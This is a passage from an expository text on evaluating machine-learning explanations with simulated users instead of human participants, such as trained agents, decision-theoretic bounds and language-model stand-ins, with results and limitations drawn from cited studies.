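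The trainee may also mistake the heatmap for evidence that the network is using the right part of the image. A hospital that wants to know whether its network relies on a scanner's marks needs a faithful explanation and has good reason to reject one that fails a sound test. For a program that only teaches trainees to find fractures, it matters more that the explanation shows the fracture correctly than that it is faithful, and a faithfulness score doesn't measure whether it does.

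## Can a computed stand-in for the user close the gap?

A computed stand-in can partly close the gap. A deletion or infidelity score doesn't depend on what the user wants to do with an explanation. Some researchers therefore replace the user with a program, give it a stated task, and score the explanation by how well the program performs, so the test still needs no participants. The program can be a small model trained for the task, a calculation of what an ideal decision-maker would do, or a language model told to act as a participant.

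### Training a model on what the user would see

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called SimEvals, short for simulated evaluations. The researcher starts with a question the user has to answer, such as "Will this network report a fracture?", and a rule that gives the right answer, here the network's own output. The researcher then decides what the user would see, such as an X-ray with a heatmap, and generates many examples, each paired with the right answer. A separate model, the *agent*, learns to answer the question from these examples, much as a participant learns from practice trials. The score is the agent's accuracy on new examples. The researcher repeats the process with other heatmap methods and with no heatmap, and compares the scores.

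Chen and colleagues tried three tasks, all on tables of data. One was the forward simulation task from Hase and Bansal's study. In another, the agent had to predict whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. In the third, it had to detect a fault in a model's training data, where the ages of 10% of the high earners had been replaced with the average age, 38. The examples for the last two tasks came from many models, so the agent had to learn a general way to use the explanations instead of memorising one model.

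The team took the human results on forward simulation from Hase and Bansal. For each of the other tasks, they recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 for each type of explanation. Each person answered 15 practice questions and 15 test questions. In the table, Anchors explains a prediction with a rule, and GAM shows a separate curve for each feature. The agent had 16 training examples for the first two tasks. For the third, each question came with 1,000 cases.

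| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Fault in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
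| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Where the agent did much better with one explanation than with another, people did too. The best explanation also depended on the task. LIME was the only one that helped in judging the effect of raising a feature, but it was the least helpful for finding the fault, so no single score for LIME and SHAP could have predicted both results. Chen and colleagues point out that a positive SHAP number doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. An applicant's age of 45 might count in their favour compared with the average applicant, even if being older would count against them. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near the case, so its numbers are better suited to judging the effect of a change.

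The agent was far more accurate than people, though. After 16 examples with LIME, it correctly answered 94.5% of the questions about raising a feature, while people averaged 69.4% after 15. Many participants learned to use LIME's numbers, but others did not. In the search for the fault, LIME raised the agent's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points over what it achieved with the model's predictions alone, but the difference between the two groups of people was not statistically significant.

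A high score therefore shows that the information is present, but a person may still fail to extract it. The agent receives numbers, so colours, layout and human biases don't affect it. If a developer reversed the sign of every second pixel in a heatmap, a suitable agent could learn to undo the change and might score as well as before, but no doctor could read the result. An explanation can also give the answer away. A heatmap with the word "fracture" printed in the corner would make forward simulation trivial, whatever else it showed. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to choose explanations that also do well on faithfulness and stability.

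Something similar may have inflated the agent's scores on forward simulation. The agent's rankings agree with those from Hase and Bansal's students, but unlike the students, the agent received an explanation of every case it had to predict. LIME's numbers roughly add up to the model's score, so the agent may only have had to add them.

A low score is not conclusive either, because it may depend on how many cases the agent sees. With SHAP explanations of a single case, the agent detected the fault only 63.2% of the time, compared with 84% for ten cases and 99.8% for 100. A researcher who had tried only single cases might have rejected SHAP. Chen and colleagues used this result to design their study with people, who saw the explanations of 1,000 cases together as scatter plots. Helping to design user studies seems the best use of the method, since testing each number of cases on a new group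 of participants would have been expensive.

### The most an ideal decision-maker could gain

*Explanations are a Means to an End* replaces the trained agent with a calculation. The researcher lists the possible actions, the possible states of the world, and the payoff of each action in each state. Past cases supply the odds of each state given the available information, V. An ideal decision-maker knows these odds exactly and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff:

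R(V) = the average, over the values of V, of the highest expected payoff given that value

R(all the data) − R(nothing) is the most an ideal decision-maker could gain from information about individual cases. It depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. R(explanation) − R(nothing) is the gain from seeing one explanation and nothing else.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor can accept a fracture network's verdict or ask a specialist to recheck it. Accepting is worth 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Rechecking always gives the right answer but takes time, so it is worth 0.7. The network is wrong on 20 of every 100 X-rays. Its heatmap marks the bone on 80 of the 100, and 5 of those verdicts are wrong. It marks the corner of the image on the other 20, and 15 of those verdicts are wrong. Suppose an ideal reader could tell from the X-ray itself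 exactly which verdicts are wrong.

| Information | Best policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None about the individual case | Accept every verdict | 0.80 |
| The heatmap alone | Recheck when it marks the corner | (75 + 20 × 0.7)/100 = 0.89 |
| All the data | Recheck only the wrong verdicts | (80 + 20 × 0.7)/100 = 0.94 |

The overall bound is 0.14, and the heatmap alone could provide 0.09 of it, but this does not show that the heatmap will help. Doctors who ignored it and accepted every verdict would gain nothing, and those who misread it and rechecked the X-rays where it marks the bone would average only 0.61.

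An overall bound near zero is more decisive. If the network were wrong only once in 1,000 X-rays, accepting every verdict would give a payoff of 0.999 and perfect information would give 0.9997, so no heatmap could add more than 0.0007 to the best simple policy. A heatmap could still help doctors who had been rechecking everything, for a payoff of 0.7. They would gain almost 0.3 if it led them to accept the verdicts, but they would gain as much from being told how rarely the network is wrong, as Guo, Ustun and Hullman note for cases of this kind.

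A low value for the explanation alone is weaker evidence. Suppose rechecking were worth only 0.2. Accepting the verdict would be worth 0.25 even when the heatmap marked the corner, so the heatmap alone would never change the best decision and its value would be zero. The overall bound would still be 0.04, and a doctor could gain some of that if the heatmap made them look harder at the X-ray. Guo, Ustun and Hullman make this criticism of SimEvals, which measure only the information an explanation conveys. A statement of the model's accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't help an agent tell one case from another, but people might still learn from it when to rely on their own judgement.

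These bounds are hard to estimate from real data. No two X-rays are identical, so a program that looked up past cases would find one match for each image and appear to be right every time. The researchers therefore group similar cases and keep only groupings that work almost as well on cases held back for testing. If the groups are too coarse, they leave out information a doctor could use, and the estimate of the "most anyone could gain" will be too low.

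They tried the method on two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Heatmaps and similar examples each offered about 40% to 50% of the overall bound on their own. Heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar examples raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points, so the information in the highlighting may not account for much of the improvement from heatmaps.

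In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. To find out what the explanations could add, the researchers gave the ideal decision-maker the judgements people had made without explanations. The explanations added almost nothing to these judgements, and people's accuracy changed by between −2 and 1 points when they saw the explanations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their method would have predicted this before the study. But it would have needed people's unaided judgements first, so this version of the test still requires participants.

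Their third demonstration comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. They trained two language models, one on toxic comments and one on other comments. The task was to decide which kind of comment a model had learned from, given a prompt, the model's reply and descriptions of up to five internal features from a sparse autoencoder. For an ideal decision-maker, the descriptions of three features carried nearly all the useful information, leaving only about 4% of the overall bound.

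Another language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the descriptions and also stood in for the human auditor. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but rose by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points with three, four and five features, respectively. The explanation contained the answer, but the simulated auditor mostly failed to use it. We can't tell from this whether a human would have done better.

### Language models as participants

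A language model is an attractive substitute for a human participant because it can read instructions, look at a chart and answer a questionnaire without special training, but its answers may not resemble people's.

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a published study with seven language models in place of people. The study compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which state what led to a decision, on a familiar topic (whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving) and an unfamiliar one (whether a chemical is safe). The two best models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. The models did best at predicting the system's decisions and worst at reporting their confidence. Their average answers differed from people's even where the comparisons came out the same way.

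*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports a wider test, using 14 newer models and adapted versions of five studies. The test checked only whether a model ranks explanations in the same order as people do. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

| Task | Compared | Average correlation | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a medical model | Three dashboards | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
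| Learning a rule | Two explanations and none | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Predicting incomes with AI advice | Two explanations and no advice | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Choosing a film | Five explanations and none | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Following advice after a loan refusal | 200 plans | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

The overall average of 0.65 is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the tasks rank only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, and half of those give a correlation of at least 0.5, so one model could easily reach that by luck. The results for the whole group of models are more convincing. On the learning task, eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly, when guessing would give two or three. The loan figure measures whether the models, like people, were less willing to carry out larger changes. It does not compare the models' ratings with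 people's ratings of the same plans.

Kenny and colleagues explain why a language model could rank explanations correctly even when its scores are wrong. The ranking stays correct if the model's errors for two explanations differ by less than the gap between people's results. On the learning task, people scored 63.6% with counterfactuals and 61.4% with causal explanations, a gap of 2.2 points. If a model scored 10 points too high on the first and 12 points too high on the second, it would still put counterfactuals ahead by 0.2 points, but if the second error were 13 points, the order would reverse.

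The method should therefore work best for comparing explanations with very different effects, and Kenny and colleagues recommend it for that use. But a developer often wants to choose between two similar heatmap methods, where a small error could change the result. Extra runs won't fix this. With 100 runs, the models reproduced about 93% of the comparisons they would make with all the data, but that shows only that each model's results are consistent.

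A language model's training data can also cover things that participants don't know. The original learning study taught people about blood alcohol with a formula that was probably in the models' training data, so Kenny and colleagues replaced it with an invented rule about features called X1 to X5. In another task, participants used AI advice to work out people's professions from short biographies. The researchers left this task out of the main results because the models did so well without help that an explanation could do little to improve their accuracy. A hospital that used a language model in place of a trainee might have the same problem, because the model's training data may already cover the medicine that the explanation is supposed to teach.

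### Checking predictions against the model

Asking the language model to predict what the explained model will do avoids part of this problem, because running the explained model shows whether each prediction is right. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a benchmark of this kind from Crafter, a game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three programs to play it, one to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with one of the programs, a situation in the game and a question such as "Why does the model craft a pickaxe instead of a sword?"

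A language model reads the explanation and derives five predictions from it. If the explanation is that the program made a pickaxe to mine iron, the model might predict that the program would act differently with no iron nearby. The benchmark removes the nearby iron from the game, runs the program and records whether the prediction was right. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Explanations that a language model wrote using standard tools such as SHAP scored 0.17, although their relevance and fluency were rated 0.99 by other automated measures. Kim and colleagues then had the language model test each claim in its draft by changing the game and running the program, and remove the claims that failed. This raised the score to 0.46. When the model was asked to reflect on its draft without running tests, the score was 0.18, so the improvement came from the testing rather than the rewriting.

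Some of this gain may come from the method's similarity to the benchmark, since both change the game and run the program. Each explanation is also tested on predictions derived from it, so one that makes a few simple claims may get easier predictions than one that describes the program's whole strategy. No people took part, and the same language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the explanations and derived the predictions. The score is good evidence of whether an explanation's claims hold, but a player reading the explanation might not think of the same predictions.

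Even with this check, prior knowledge can produce a high score. Kim and colleagues also tried familiar tables about diabetes, credit and reoffending. The evaluator had to predict whether a change would raise or lower a model's output, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best score, 0.74, went to a language model that wrote its explanations without explanation tools. It could guess that more previous crimes would raise a predicted risk of reoffending, and a well-trained model usually agrees. When the researchers removed each model's most important feature and retrained the model, the score without tools fell (to 0.68 in their text and 0.60 in their table), while the score for explanations with tested claims stayed at about 0.7. A simulated user is therefore worth testing on a model that behaves unexpectedly.

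### What is lost by naming a task

A deletion test needs only a model, an explanation and a removal rule. A test with a simulated user also needs a question with known right answers, and often new training. Its result holds only for that question.

Researchers can also choose the wrong task. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, argue that how an explanation will be used determines which qualities matter. An engineer looking for a fault may insist on faithfulness, while someone making a quick decision might accept slightly less faithfulness in exchange for a shorter explanation. They cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which tasks such as predicting a model's output were a poor guide to success in real tasks. Forward simulation is the easiest task to automate because the model supplies the right answers, so researchers may be tempted to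 use it even when users don't need to predict the model's output. For users who need to know when to distrust a prediction, Liao and colleagues suggest measuring whether the uncertainty an explanation conveys matches how often the model is wrong.

Tests of real decisions also require knowing what was true, not just what the model did. For the hospital data behind their biopsy example, Guo, Ustun and Hullman used blood tests to establish which patients had heart problems. If a radiologist had to label each case instead, the test would no longer be function-level in the narrow sense, even though no participant would have used the explanation.

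Choosing the payoffs is also difficult, because doctors may disagree about how much worse it is to miss a disease than to order an unnecessary biopsy. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest calculating the bound for a range of payoffs and reporting the lowest bound. This is cautious, but it could make a method that is valuable to one group of doctors look worthless because of payoffs that only another group would choose.

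The developer of a general heatmap library doesn't know who will use it or for what. They could run simulated users on several tasks, but as with LIME and SHAP, the results may not identify a single best method.
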